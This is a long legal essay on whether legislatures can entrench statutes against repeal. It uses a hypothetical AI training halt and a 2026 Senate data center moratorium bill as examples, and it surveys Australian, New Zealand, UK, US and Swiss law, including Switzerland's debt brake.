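An AI trigger would probably fall outside section 6. Whether the section applies depends on what the later law is about, and a law repealing the example statute is about AI developers and their training runs, not how Parliament is made up or how it works. However, the High Court has left the words "powers or procedure" largely undefined, so there is some room for argument.

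In *Manner and form mysteries highlighted but unresolved in Mineralogy v WA*, Twomey (2021) describes an attempt to stretch the word "powers" in section 6. Western Australia had made an agreement with the mining company Mineralogy and passed an Act giving it legal force. In 2020 the state passed another Act that overrode parts of the agreement. Mineralogy argued, among other things, that the 2020 Act concerned Parliament's "powers" because it used them in an unusually far-reaching way. Justice Gageler remarked during the hearing that Parliament was just making a law, as parliaments do. Twomey agrees that the limit in section 6 would be pointless if every use of power counted. The court decided the case on another ground, that the agreement's rules for changing its terms never applied to Parliament's own Acts.

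Someone defending a lock on an AI law has a better argument than Mineralogy had. A bill that removes a two-thirds clause changes parliamentary procedure, since it changes how many votes a later bill will need. Section 6 might therefore protect the clause even if it does not protect the halt. But a hostile majority could keep the clause and repeal only the halt. Section 6 would not apply to that bill, because it would concern only AI. The two-thirds clause would then have no more force than any other state law, and the Privy Council held in *McCawley v The King* (1920) that a state parliament can override even its own constitution by a later inconsistent Act.

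In *Mineralogy*, the company also claimed that Parliament could not change the agreement without its consent. Twomey explains that such a rule gives legislative power to an outsider, while section 6 supports only rules about how Parliament uses its power. Voters in a referendum can count as part of the lawmaking process, unlike a mining company. A clause allowing repeal only if the AI evaluator agreed would probably fail for the same reason.

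### Victoria's fracking ban

The closest real comparison to a locked AI halt is the Australian state of Victoria's ban on fracking, the extraction of gas by fracturing rock underground. Victoria passed the ban as an ordinary Act in 2017. The Labor government then promised to put it into the state constitution, and did so in March 2021. Under the amendment, a bill to remove or weaken the ban needs three fifths of both Houses, according to a statement on the bill in the Parliament of Victoria (2020). That means 53 of the 88 members of the lower house. An ordinary bill can pass there with 31 votes if only 60 members turn up, according to the Parliament of Victoria's *Amending the Victorian Constitution*.

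Victoria's Labor government openly aimed to "make it harder for future Liberal and National governments" to put farming at risk, according to the Premier of Victoria's *Enshrining Victoria’s Ban On Fracking Forever* (2021). Labor met the standard it set for others, since the upper house passed the bill by the special majority, according to Victorian Legislation's *Constitution Amendment (Fracking Ban) Bill 2020* (2020).

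It is doubtful that the lock binds anyone. Before the government published its bill, Piggott-McKellar predicted that a constitutional ban would be a political barrier, not a legal one, because fracking has nothing to do with the constitution, powers or procedure of Parliament. Twomey considers the question unsettled until the High Court explains what "powers" means. Victoria has put similar locks on public water services and the office of the state prosecutor. In September 2024 its upper house approved another by special majority, Victorian Legislation's *Constitution Amendment (SEC) Bill 2023* (2023), which concerns the state-owned electricity company. Saunders and Dziedzic find it odd that nobody has fully tested whether locks on such subjects work.

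A test is now more likely because a coalition of the Liberal and National parties took power in Victoria after the November 2026 election, and the make-up of the new parliament could slow even the government's ordinary bills, according to The Queenslander's *Premier launches laws blitz buoyed by election record* (2026). If the new government wants to allow fracking, it can seek a three-fifths majority for repeal, or it can pass the repeal by simple majority and defend it in court. The second course would expose it to the accusation that it broke the constitution to help gas companies, which may deter it more than the legal risk.

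### Locks that majorities removed or bypassed

New Zealand abandoned a lock of this kind within weeks because of objections to the lock itself. In November 2022, Labour and Green MPs added a clause to a bill reorganizing water services. Under the clause, a later Parliament would have needed 60% of MPs or a referendum to weaken the provisions that kept water assets in public ownership. The two parties held 75 of the 120 seats (62.5%), enough for a 60% lock but not for the 75% lock that New Zealand has long placed on a few basic electoral rules, such as the voting age.

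Constitutional lawyers objected, including some who opposed privatization. Until then, the parties had used such locks only for election rules and had agreed on them across party lines. If a government could lock in a contested policy with a narrow supermajority, the next government could do the same with taxes or prison sentences. Ministers called the clause a mistake, and Parliament removed it in December, before the bill became law. The next government, which held 68 of 123 seats (55%), repealed the whole water law in February 2024. Under the original clause, it would have needed 74 votes to remove the ownership rules, unless it argued that the clause did not bind it.

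The 75% electoral lock has done much better, although a simple majority could repeal the section that creates it and then change the voting age the next day. Since 1956 no government has tried this. Both main parties expect to spend time in opposition, and neither wants the other to be free to rewrite the election rules.

Ontario's Taxpayer Protection Act of 1999 required a government to hold a referendum before raising certain taxes or creating a new one, unless it had announced the increase before winning an election. Dalton McGuinty, the Liberal leader, signed a public pledge to respect the Act during the 2003 campaign. He won, found a large deficit, and introduced a health premium in his 2004 budget without a referendum. The budget bill amended the Act to exempt the new charge. The Canadian Taxpayers Federation, a campaign group, challenged the change in court and lost. The Ontario Superior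 Court accepted that the legislature could amend the Act by an ordinary vote.

Under the United Kingdom's Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011, an early election required the support of two-thirds of all MPs, or 434 of 650, unless the government lost a vote of confidence. Theresa May won 522 votes in 2017. Boris Johnson failed three times in the autumn of 2019, getting only 299 votes on 28 October. The next day his government introduced a bill setting an election for 12 December. Like any other bill, it needed only a simple majority, and the Commons passed it by 438 votes to 20.

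That total would also have met the two-thirds threshold, but the government no longer needed to reach it. Opponents could have blocked a motion by staying away, but they could defeat the bill only by outvoting its supporters. The episode did not test the manner and form theory, because the 2011 Act applied its threshold to a motion of the Commons and placed no restriction on later Acts. Parliament repealed the 2011 Act in 2022, again by an ordinary vote.

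### A two-thirds clause in the example statute

Suppose the legislature adds a self-protecting clause to the example statute:

*No bill to repeal or amend this Act, including this section, may become law unless two thirds of all members of each House have voted for it.*

In several countries, the constitution sets how many votes an ordinary bill needs, and an ordinary statute cannot override it. Sections 23 and 40 of Australia's constitution require both houses of the federal Parliament to decide questions by a majority of votes, and section 6 of the Australia Act covers only the states. The constitutions of Canada, South Africa and Sri Lanka contain similar majority rules. A clause requiring a supermajority for repeal would therefore very likely fail in all four national legislatures. South Africa and Sri Lanka require a two-thirds majority for many constitutional amendments, but an ordinary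 Act cannot get that protection.

Ontario is a little less clear. The Canadian constitution applies the majority rule to Ontario's legislature too, but a province may amend its own constitution, and supporters could argue that the clause does so. The clause would also expressly protect itself. But the 2004 judgment offers supporters little help, and a government with a simple majority would probably try to repeal the clause anyway.

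In an Australian state, a simple majority could probably repeal the halt, for the same reasons that Victoria's fracking lock is doubtful. A state could make the clause slightly more likely to hold by putting it in its constitution, as Victoria did. That would make the clause politically harder to ignore, but a law halting AI would still not concern parliamentary procedure.

New Zealand has no constitution that ranks above ordinary Acts, and its courts have never struck down an Act for breaching a lock. They would probably take the electoral lock seriously. A two-thirds lock on AI policy would be harder to enact, because the House's rules require a proposed lock to pass by the same majority it would impose. In 2022 that would have meant 80 of 120 votes, five more than Labour and the Greens had.

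A UK court would probably still follow the orthodox view and apply a repeal passed by 326 MPs. Lord Steyn's and Lady Hale's remarks give the opposing view a respectable case, but judges would have to be willing to depart from what earlier courts have said about binding successors. Even if the clause did bind, a prime minister with two thirds of the Commons could follow South Africa's example in the Lords by having the King appoint enough new peers.

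Doubt about a lock's validity could still matter more for an AI halt than for most laws. Marquet went to court on 21 December 2001, and the High Court ruled on 13 November 2003, almost 23 months later. The halt in the example statute lasts 90 days. If a clerk declined to send the repeal for assent until judges had ruled, or a court suspended the repeal while it considered the clause, the halt could last all 90 days even if the lock was later held invalid. Courts can move much faster in an emergency, and a developer losing money every day would press them to do so. But the repealing majority would have to win the case within weeks to save the training run.

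## Can Congress or a US state legislature entrench a statute?

American judges state the rule against binding successors in much the same words as English judges, but they cannot rely on the English reason for it. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century jurist whose *Commentaries* taught many early American lawyers, argued that a sovereign Parliament "acknowledges no superior upon earth", and that an earlier Parliament whose laws bound a later one would be its superior. Congress has a superior in the US Constitution, which lists its powers, and courts set aside Acts that go beyond them.

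Congress, like Ceylon's Parliament in *Ranasinghe*, must therefore obey the constitution that created it. The US Constitution has no clause on whether a statute may restrict its own repeal, so American lawyers have had to look for the rule in past cases, clauses about other subjects and the Constitution's overall design. State legislatures have broader lawmaking power than Congress, within limits set by their own constitutions and the federal one.

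Courts usually apply the rule as the last-in-time rule, the American counterpart of implied repeal. Under it, a judge applies the later of two statutes that no fair reading can reconcile. Nobody disputes this when the earlier statute has no provision about its own priority, but scholars disagree about whether it holds when the earlier statute includes a provision giving it priority over later ones.

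### What has the Supreme Court decided?

In 1795 Georgia's legislature sold a vast area of land to speculators who had bribed many of its members. The next legislature passed an act canceling the sale. A dispute between two later owners reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810). Chief Justice John Marshall addressed the principle that one legislature cannot abridge the powers of the next, and wrote that its correctness for general legislation "can never be controverted".

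Marshall then ruled against the later legislature, which could repeal the law authorizing the sale but could not take back land already sold under it. The Federal Judicial Center explains that he treated the grants as contracts, which the Constitution's Contracts Clause forbids states to impair. His statement of the rule, one of the best-known in American law, was therefore a passing remark.

The next case arose in Ohio, which created Mahoning County in 1846 and made the town of Canfield its county seat. Before the seat could count as "permanently established" there, the townspeople had to give a $5,000 bond and donate a building plot. They did both and built a courthouse that cost more than $10,000. In 1874 the legislature authorized a move to Youngstown if the county's voters approved and Youngstown's citizens provided buildings worth at least $100,000. The voters approved, and according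 to the Mahoning Valley Historical Society (2021), the seat moved in 1876 while Canfield's supporters were still fighting the move in court.

Their lawyer, the future president James A. Garfield, argued that the town had paid for a permanent county seat, which made the 1846 Act a contract that Ohio could not break. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Newton v. Commissioners* (1880). It held that there can be "no irrepealable law" on "governmental subjects", such as where courts sit, because successive legislatures stand on "a footing of perfect equality". On a narrower ground, it added that even if Ohio had made a contract, the state had kept it, because "permanently established" meant only that the state put the seat in Canfield intending it to stay.

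The passage about equality was one of the reasons for the decision, so it carries more weight than Marshall's remark. But the case decided only whether the Constitution protected the 1846 Act as a contract, and nothing in that Act restricted its repeal. The Court also approved an older Indiana decision about a statute with stronger wording. That statute had fixed the seat of Dearborn County in one place "for ever thereafter", and the state's judges still let a later legislature move it.

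In *Manigault v. Springs* (1905), the Supreme Court considered a South Carolina statute that required public notice before the legislature passed certain kinds of bills. The legislature had later passed such a bill without notice. The Court held that a later legislature could disregard the requirement because it came from an ordinary statute, not the state constitution.

Congress "perpetually dedicated" Rock Creek Park in Washington to public use in 1890, and made nearby landowners pay towards it because the park would raise the value of their land. A later Congress ordered the city's commissioners to build a fire engine house in the park. The neighbors sued, saying they had paid for a permanent park. In *Reichelderfer v. Quinn* (1932), the Court held that the 1890 Act had not given them a right to keep the land as a park. It added that the will of one Congress "does not impose itself upon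 those to follow". But it had already found that Congress "did not purport to deprive itself of the power" to change its policy, so it did not have to decide what would happen if Congress tried.

The most recent of the main cases arose from the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Federal regulators had persuaded healthy institutions to take over failing ones by promising lenient accounting treatment, which Congress abolished in 1989. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the Court held the government liable in damages for breaking its contracts, but the 1989 law stayed in force. Justice David Souter discussed the successor rule at length in what the Fed Circuit Blog notes was only a plurality opinion. His account of the rule was not a holding, because the companies sought compensation and did not ask the Court to set the law aside.

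None of these cases concerned a federal statute that forbade its own repeal or required a supermajority for it. Such statutes are very rare, and Doran (2018), in *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy*, doubts that any exist. The Court has repeated the rule for two centuries but has never had to apply it to a serious attempt by Congress to break it.

### A policy, a repeal rule and a rule that protects itself

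Most American scholars took the rule against entrenchment for granted until Posner and Vermeule (2002) attacked it. In *Legislative Entrenchment*, they argue that legislatures should be free to bind their successors and that no clause of the Constitution forbids it.

The first question is whether entrenchment is even logically possible. Suppose a statute contains a policy, P, that bans bicycles from a park, and a repeal rule, R, that allows only a two-thirds majority to repeal P. A later majority of 51% can repeal R, which nothing protects, and then repeal P. Adding another rule to protect R doesn't solve this, because the majority can repeal that rule first.

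Posner and Vermeule propose a rule, R*, that requires a two-thirds vote to repeal either P or R* itself. Under R*, a simple majority can't repeal the entrenching rule first and then P. The New South Wales referendum requirement in *Trethowan* protected itself in the same way. The example statute's two-thirds clause is also an R*, since it covers "this Act, including this section".

R* shows that entrenchment is coherent, but not that it is lawful. Cicero's objection still applies, because R* is only a statute, and a judge who always follows the latest statute will follow one that repeals P and R* together. Posner and Vermeule partly concede this in a footnote, which they credit to another law professor, David Strauss. Judges in a legal system that accepts entrenched statutes can refuse to allow the two-step repeal even without R*, and R* makes no difference in a system that does not accept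 them.

The answer then depends on whether the US Constitution permits entrenched statutes. Posner and Vermeule examine the clauses that might prohibit them. Article I gives Congress "all legislative Powers herein granted", but it does not divide those powers among successive Congresses. The framers wrote several traditional limits on legislatures into the text, such as the ban on punishing people for acts that were legal when they did them, but nothing about binding successors.

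The reasoning in *Newton* relied on the equality of successive legislatures, but Posner and Vermeule point out that a rule letting every legislature bind the next also treats them all alike. They compare entrenchment to a sunset clause, which makes a law lapse on a set date unless a later Congress acts to keep it. Nobody considers sunset clauses unconstitutional. They also find it odd to defend the rule against entrenchment by appealing to tradition, because that lets the habits of past legislatures bind present ones.

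The comparison with sunset clauses is clever but weak. A Congress that dislikes a sunset clause can get what it wants by passing a new law through the ordinary procedure, but a Congress facing R* cannot. Posner and Vermeule foresee this answer and say that it begs the question, because it assumes that a later Congress is entitled to get its way by passing a law. It does assume this, but that entitlement is what most people understand by the power to legislate.

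Posner and Vermeule concede that a statute changing Article I's procedure for how a bill becomes law would be invalid for reasons unrelated to entrenchment. The Constitution requires two thirds for particular decisions, such as overriding a veto or approving a treaty, which suggests that a simple majority is enough for everything else. If so, a statutory two-thirds rule would be invalid even under their theory.

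A drafter could avoid this by leaving the voting rules alone and banning repeal of the statute entirely. A later repeal would then be properly enacted but have no effect. On this point, an absolute ban is easier to defend than a two-thirds requirement, even though it is stricter.

### The replies

In *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*, Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003) base their reply on the clause that lets each house "determine the Rules of its Proceedings". According to Doran's summary, they read the clause as guaranteeing every Congress the same full control over how it passes laws, so an earlier Congress that could impose a supermajority requirement on a later one would cancel the clause for it.

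Doran finds this argument circular because Roberts and Chemerinsky choose the reading that favors the later Congress without showing why it is right. The clause does not mention time, as Chemerinsky himself had written in an earlier article with Catherine Fisk. One can also read it as letting today's House make rules that bind tomorrow's, and on that reading a ban on entrenchment would take power away from the earlier House.

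Part of the argument can still be defended, because the clause gives the power to each house separately, while a statute needs both houses and usually the president's signature. If R* bound the House of Representatives, a majority of the House could not change its own voting rule without the agreement of the Senate and the president. That would take from the House a power that the clause gives to it alone, whichever Congress passed the statute. But this defense applies only to procedural rules, not to a statute that declared later repeals ineffective regardless of how the houses voted.

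McGinnis and Rappaport argue from the Constitution's amendment procedure that a law preventing a successor from acting would "function as a constitutional restraint" on it, in a passage from their earlier work quoted in Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013). Article V is the only route to such a restraint. Two thirds of both houses, or a convention called at the request of two thirds of the states, must propose an amendment, and three quarters of the states must then approve it. Rappaport and McGinnis's *Symmetric Entrenchment* (2003) adds that the framers adopted the traditional rule against entrenchment. It relies on early comments by James Madison that the debate had overlooked.

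The historical evidence is mixed. Posner and Vermeule also cite Madison for support, in a February 1790 letter to Thomas Jefferson. They read his letter as recognizing a class of laws, between constitutions and ordinary statutes, that a legislature cannot revoke at will.

They answer the argument from Article V by saying that an entrenched statute is not an amendment. Such a statute could not give Congress new powers or abolish freedom of speech, and a constitutional amendment could overturn it. Doran agrees that Article V does not settle the matter, because it deals only with changes to the Constitution.

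Even so, an example shows why the argument is persuasive. Suppose 218 of the 435 members of the House and 51 of the 100 senators pass an AI halt that no one may ever repeal, and the president signs it. If the clause works, the halt can be lifted only by a constitutional amendment, which 38 states must ratify. A bare majority in each chamber would have created a rule nearly as hard to remove as the First Amendment. The framers made the Constitution hard to amend, so they are unlikely to have meant to give Congress an easy way to get much the same result. This is an inference from the Constitution's design, so it will not satisfy someone who insists on an express prohibition.

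Posner and Vermeule take no position on whether courts should enforce an entrenched statute, and argue only that a later Congress has a legal duty to respect it. Sterk (2003), in *Retrenchment on Entrenchment*, thinks this omission leaves their case incoherent. His objection is strong because a court cannot always avoid the question. Suppose Congress repeals the bicycle ban by 51%, and a police officer then fines a cyclist under the old law. The cyclist relies on the repeal and the city relies on R*, so the judge must either enforce R* or refuse to. If courts always refused, R* would bind only majorities that chose to obey it.

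Doran reaches a similar practical conclusion from the rules clause, without claiming that the clause makes entrenchment illegal. Each house decides for itself whether it has properly passed a bill, and since *United States v. Ballin* (1892) the Supreme Court has left those decisions almost entirely alone. If a later Congress ignores R* and declares a repeal passed, the declaration itself makes the repeal valid. This argument works well against a two-thirds requirement but is less convincing against an absolute ban on repeal, because a judge could accept that the repeal had passed and still have to decide which of the two statutes prevailed.

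Doran also faults Posner and Vermeule for treating the Constitution's silence on entrenchment as permission. Congress has only the powers that the Constitution grants, so the lack of a ban is not enough to permit entrenchment. Posner and Vermeule can reply that Congress may pass laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out its other powers, and that courts read those words generously. But that leaves open the original question of whether Congress's powers include binding a future Congress.

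Neither side proves its case from the text, but the opponents of entrenchment have the stronger argument. Two centuries of consistent judicial statements support them, as do the structure of Article V and the practical problem that Sterk identifies. Posner and Vermeule would need a court to abandon a rule that the Supreme Court has treated as obvious since 1810.

The example statute's two-thirds clause would therefore almost certainly not bind a later Congress. If a repeal passed the House by 218 votes to 217 and the Senate by 51 to 49, and the president signed it, a developer could resume training at once. A regulator who sued for penalties would have to ask a judge to ignore the most recent Act of Congress on the subject. The Senate's own rules might delay the vote, but those rules are separate from a clause in a statute.

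A state legislature probably could not entrench a statute either. *Newton* and *Manigault* both concerned state statutes, and many state constitutions fix the number of votes a bill needs. California's constitution, for example, requires a majority of the members of each house to pass an ordinary bill, so a statute could not require two thirds for its own repeal.

### Does a later law have to mention the earlier one?

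An express-reference clause requires much less than R*. It lets any majority override a statute, as long as the later law does so explicitly. *Dead-Hand Control and “Magical Passwords”*, a post on the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s Notice & Comment blog, distinguishes two types. The stricter type requires the later law to name the earlier statute, while the looser type only requires it to state the contrary rule expressly. A search of federal law for the phrase "specifically cites" found about ten examples of the stricter type, mostly on government information. One is a patent law provision that purports to take precedence over any future Act that does not cite it.

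The Supreme Court has never let a clause requiring express changes defeat a later law whose meaning was clear. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 provides that no later statute may modify some of its provisions, including its hearing rules, "except to the extent that it does so expressly". In 1952 Congress set up deportation hearings under officers who answered to the immigration service's own investigators and managers, which conflicted with the 1946 rules. The new law did not mention the older one, and a sentence overriding it in an early draft was removed without explanation. In *Marcello v. Bonds* (1955), the Court applied the new procedure anyway, because the text and the debates showed what Congress wanted.

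In *Lockhart v. United States* (2005), the government was withholding a man's Social Security payments to collect his unpaid student loans. The Social Security Act protects benefits unless a later law expressly refers to that protection. The Court found that a 1996 law did so, and therefore did not need to decide whether Congress had to include the reference. Justice Antonin Scalia addressed that question in a concurrence. Borrowing a phrase from *Marcello*, he wrote that a later law that plainly conflicts with an earlier one governs, with or without an express reference "or other 'magical password.'" Courts often cite his concurrence, which Notice & Comment quotes, but it does not bind them.

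The Court went further in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012). Under an 1871 statute, a new criminal law does not reduce penalties for earlier crimes unless it "shall so expressly provide". Congress reduced sentences for crack cocaine in 2010 without mentioning people who had already committed their offenses but were still awaiting sentence. The Court gave them the lower penalties. Its decision that the 1871 requirement was not strictly binding was a holding, because they could not have benefited otherwise. But the Court kept the 1871 Act as a background principle for interpreting later laws. Notice & Comment adds that *Dorsey* is weaker support for opponents of these clauses than it looks, because another sentencing statute supported the lower penalties.

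Two federal appeals courts reached opposite results about the same law within three weeks. An exemption in the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold documents that another statute makes confidential. In the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009, Congress provided that a new confidentiality statute would count only if it specifically cited that exemption. Since 2003, Congress had attached the Tiahrt Rider to its spending bills, which restricted the release of data that the government uses to trace guns. Versions of the rider passed after the 2009 act kept nearly the same wording and did not cite the exemption.

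On 3 December 2020, the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, held that the later riders did not count. Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented and called the citation requirement unconstitutional. In his view, a bill becomes law when both houses pass it and the president signs it, and an earlier Congress cannot add further conditions. On 23 December the Second Circuit, in New York, held that the riders did count, because Congress was not bound to follow its own citation rule.

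The two courts disagreed less than their results suggest, since neither majority struck down the citation requirement. The Ninth Circuit declined to discuss the constitutional argument and asked whether the rider conflicted with the 2009 Act. It also relied on the Supreme Court's strong reluctance to find that a spending bill has repealed a permanent law by implication. The Second Circuit thought Congress had made itself clear by reenacting a familiar provision two months after the 2009 Act. It stressed that the citation rule could still guide courts in reading more ambiguous statutes.

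Bumatay's position would go too far if other courts adopted it. This kind of clause does not change how many votes a bill needs, and any majority can satisfy it by adding a sentence. Notice & Comment observes that judges impose similar requirements when they refuse to read certain results into a statute without a plain statement from Congress. It would be strange to bar Congress from setting such a requirement in advance.

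After *Dorsey*, an express-reference clause strongly guides judges in interpreting later laws. It will probably decide the case if the later law is ambiguous and fail if the later law is clear. This protection is close to what Lord Justice Laws gave constitutional statutes in Britain, except that an American legislature can write the clause into any statute.

### The data center moratorium

Such a clause appears in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill that Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced as S. 4214 on 25 March. Section 3(b) would stop all construction and upgrading of AI data centers from the day the bill became law. The bill's definition of an AI data center covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or that have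 certain kinds of liquid cooling.

The moratorium would last until Congress had met two conditions. The first is that it pass one or more laws which "ensure" that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release;
- workers share in the economic gains from AI, through measures that include preventing job losses;
- any data center built or upgraded afterwards does not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment, receives no public subsidy, creates union jobs, and goes ahead only if affected communities can approve or reject it.

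The second condition is that a provision in those laws "expressly terminates the moratorium". The bill therefore combines an express-reference clause with a much more ambitious demand about what the later laws must say. Julian Eule, a scholar Doran discusses, called that kind of demand preconditional entrenchment, in which a legislature allows change only after an event it has chosen in advance.

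Suppose S. 4214 becomes law, and a later Congress passes a bill with a single line:

*Section 3(b) of the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act is repealed.*

The repeal bill does nothing for workers, electricity bills or the climate, but it would still end the moratorium. It removes the conditions along with the moratorium, so an opponent could not keep the moratorium in force by arguing that the first condition remains unmet. The courts would apply the later Act, and construction could resume as soon as it took effect, subject to other federal and state laws.

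Even Posner and Vermeule's theory would not protect the moratorium from repeal. The two conditions in S. 4214 at most restrict repeal of the ban on construction, and nothing in the bill restricts repeal of section 3(b) itself. Posner and Vermeule also accept that courts may presume against entrenchment where a statute is silent. The word "until" may only describe when the moratorium would end if Congress left section 3(b) alone, rather than attempt to restrict repeal.

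A careful majority would repeal section 4 of the bill along with section 3(b). Section 4 bans exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training and running AI models at scale, to countries without laws comparable to those "described in section 3(b)(1)". The one-line repeal of section 3(b) alone would leave the export ban in force but referring to a list that no longer existed. A court might apply the list as it stood before the repeal, in which case American companies could build data centers at home but still could not sell the chips for them to much of the world.

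The effect of a later law that allowed construction without mentioning the moratorium would be harder to predict and would depend largely on its wording. For example, the law might provide that a company with a federal energy permit "may begin construction on the day the permit is issued, notwithstanding any other provision of law". A court could not easily reconcile that with a ban on starting construction. Under *Marcello* and *Dorsey*, permit holders could probably build even though Congress had not mentioned the moratorium, which would still bind everyone else.

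The later law might instead only tell the Energy Department to "establish a process for approving data centers that meet efficiency standards". A judge could then give effect to both statutes by holding that the department may approve projects now but construction must wait until the moratorium ends. The express-termination clause would make this reading more likely because it would be a background principle of the kind that survived in *Dorsey*.

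The hardest case is money in an annual spending bill. If Congress gave the Energy Department $2 billion to build a supercomputer for training AI models, it would plainly expect someone to build it. A court following the Ninth Circuit's approach might still require the department to hold the money until Congress ended the moratorium, because judges are reluctant to read a spending bill as repealing an earlier law. The Second Circuit's approach would make it easier to argue that Congress had meant the project to go ahead. Since Congress could settle the matter by adding a sentence to the new law, the clause would mainly affect laws whose sponsors had forgotten the moratorium or had hoped to avoid a vote on it.

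## Why has Switzerland's constitutional debt brake lasted?

A legislature that cannot protect a statute from repeal may try to put its rule in the constitution, where an ordinary majority cannot remove it. Switzerland did this in 2001 with its debt brake, a limit on how much the federal government may spend each year. Parliament has applied the limit since 2003, through a banking crisis and a pandemic. Germany later modeled its own debt brake largely on the Swiss one.

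Constitutional status alone can't explain this record, because in the 1990s Switzerland already had a constitutional rule that required the federal government to pay off the shortfall on its balance sheet. The government ran up billions in new deficits anyway. *The debt brake*, a brochure from the federal finance administration, says that the required debt reduction "remained a dead letter". Repealing the old rule would have taken a national vote, just as repealing the debt brake would today, but the rule failed because politicians ignored it.

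### How the ceiling works

Article 126 of the constitution requires the federal government to keep income and spending in balance over time. Each budget must stay under a ceiling based on "expected income after taking account of the economic situation", in the English text of droit-bilingue.ch's *Federal Constitution of 18 April 1999 of the Swiss Confederation* (1999). Officials calculate the ceiling with a short formula:

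*spending ceiling = expected receipts × k*

The business-cycle factor, k, is trend output divided by the output that forecasters expect for the year. Trend output is roughly what the economy would produce in a year with neither a boom nor a slump. Suppose trend output is 816 billion Swiss francs (CHF) and forecasters expect CHF 800 billion. Then k is 816 ÷ 800 = 1.02, so a government expecting receipts of CHF 100 billion may spend CHF 102 billion and borrow the other 2 billion. In a boom, expected output might be CHF 800 billion and trend output only CHF 784 billion, which makes k 0.98. With the same receipts, the government may then spend CHF 98 billion and has to run a surplus of 2 billion.

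Tax receipts rise and fall roughly in line with output, so the formula lets the government spend about what it would collect in a normal year. It can maintain that spending when a recession reduces its receipts, but it can't spend the extra taxes from a boom. Over a full business cycle, the deficits and surpluses should cancel out.

The 2026 federal budget has a deficit but complies with the debt brake. Forecasters expected the economy to run slightly below capacity, so the rule permitted a deficit of up to CHF 717 million in the ordinary budget, which is the part that the ceiling covers. The government's draft had an ordinary deficit of CHF 609 million, leaving CHF 108 million of leeway, according to the Federal Finance Administration's *2026 budget with integrated task and financial plan for 2027 to 2029* (2025). The amended version that Parliament adopted in December 2025 had an ordinary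 deficit of about CHF 635 million, according to the Federal Finance Administration's *2026 budget wrapped up* (2026), and World Construction Network put the remaining buffer at CHF 84.6 million.

Anyone can check the calculation for 2027. The Federal Finance Administration's *Compliance with the debt brake* (2026) gives k as 1.007, and the Federal Department of Finance's *Federal finances* (2026) puts expected ordinary receipts at CHF 93.3 billion. The permitted deficit is therefore 0.007 × CHF 93.3 billion, or CHF 653 million, which matches the official figure.

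Forecasts of output and receipts can be wrong, so the finance administration compares actual spending with the ceiling after each year ends. It records any overspending in a "compensation account", and later budgets must make up any shortfall in that account.

### Exceptions and repayment

Parliament may raise the spending ceiling to meet "exceptional financial requirements". According to *Switzerland*, a Library of Congress report on Article 126, this takes an absolute majority in both chambers, or 101 of 200 votes in the National Council (the lower house) and 24 of 46 in the Council of States. A coalition that can pass a budget can usually find those votes, so this is a much weaker obstacle than the two-thirds rules in South Africa and Ceylon.

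The duty to repay is the stronger deterrent. The finance administration enters extraordinary spending in a second account, the amortization account. Future budgets must offset this spending unless extraordinary receipts, such as an additional payout from the central bank, already cover it. Parliament used the exception for extraordinary spending to help stabilize the bank UBS in 2008 and to soften the economic impact of the pandemic from 2020 to 2022.

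Switzerland also used the debt brake's exception for extraordinary spending to cover the costs of people who fled the war in Ukraine. The 2026 budget treats CHF 470 million of these costs as extraordinary, which is the main reason the overall deficit of CHF 742 million is larger than the ordinary one. From 2027, the government plans to pay all these costs from the ordinary budget, where they will compete with roads, schools and the army for money.

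### What the constitution protects and what it leaves to ordinary law

Swiss voters approved the debt brake on 2 December 2001, with 85% in favor. Even a unanimous parliament couldn't remove it without another national vote. Articles 140 and 142 of the Swiss Parliament's *Federal Constitution of the Swiss Confederation* (2024) require an amendment to win a majority of the people who vote and a majority of the cantons, Switzerland's 26 states. Six cantons have half a vote each, so there are 23 cantonal votes and an amendment needs 12. A proposal could win 55% of the national vote and still fail because most of the small cantons rejected it.

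Article 126 has only five short paragraphs. The first four set out the principle of balance, the ceiling, the exception and the duty to compensate later, and the fifth leaves the details to ordinary law. The Financial Budget Act defines k and sets the rules for the two accounts and the deadlines for repayment. Parliament can change that Act by a simple majority of those voting in each chamber. Opponents can force a referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days, but it is decided by a majority of voters, without a separate majority of cantons.

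During the pandemic, Parliament quickly made about CHF 30 billion available. The Financial Budget Act normally allowed six years to pay back extraordinary spending, which would have meant repaying CHF 5 billion a year. Parliament instead amended the Act, with effect from February 2023, to extend the deadline to 2035 and let surpluses in the ordinary budget count towards repayment.

The burden was eased without a constitutional vote because Article 126 says only that the government must compensate for overspending in later years, without saying how many. The finance administration defends the change as a way to avoid damaging the recovery with sudden cuts or tax rises, and points out that the debt must still come down. So far it has come down slowly. The pandemic debt still stood at more than CHF 26 billion in August 2026, according to *Corporate tax contributions make military funding possible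 without a tax increase* (2026), a paper by economiesuisse, the main Swiss business federation.

Courts play almost no part in enforcing the ceiling against parliament. Article 190 of the constitution requires every court, including the Federal Supreme Court, to apply federal acts, even unconstitutional ones. If parliament passed an act exempting the army from the ceiling, judges would have to apply it. The annual budget is a parliamentary decree, not an act, but Article 189 generally prevents anyone from challenging parliament's decisions in the Federal Supreme Court. Judges therefore could not strike down a budget that exceeded the ceiling by a billion francs, even though it would be unconstitutional.

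### Why has parliament complied?

If no court can make parliament obey the debt brake, parliament's reasons for obeying must be mostly political. The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, has to draft each budget under the spending ceiling, so parliament starts with a budget that complies. A member who wants to spend more than the ceiling still allows must say where the money will come from, or ask colleagues to break a rule that 85% of voters approved.

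Opponents of the rule confirm that this argument works. Alliance Sud's *The debts of others do not make our debt brake more necessary* (2025) complains that politicians use the debt brake as a "killer argument" in parliament. Alliance Sud has an interest in loosening the rule because it represents Swiss development charities, whose funding is among the first to be cut when money is short. It also argues that in the 2000s and 2010s the rules stopped the government from saving for leaner years by forcing it to use its surpluses to pay down debt.

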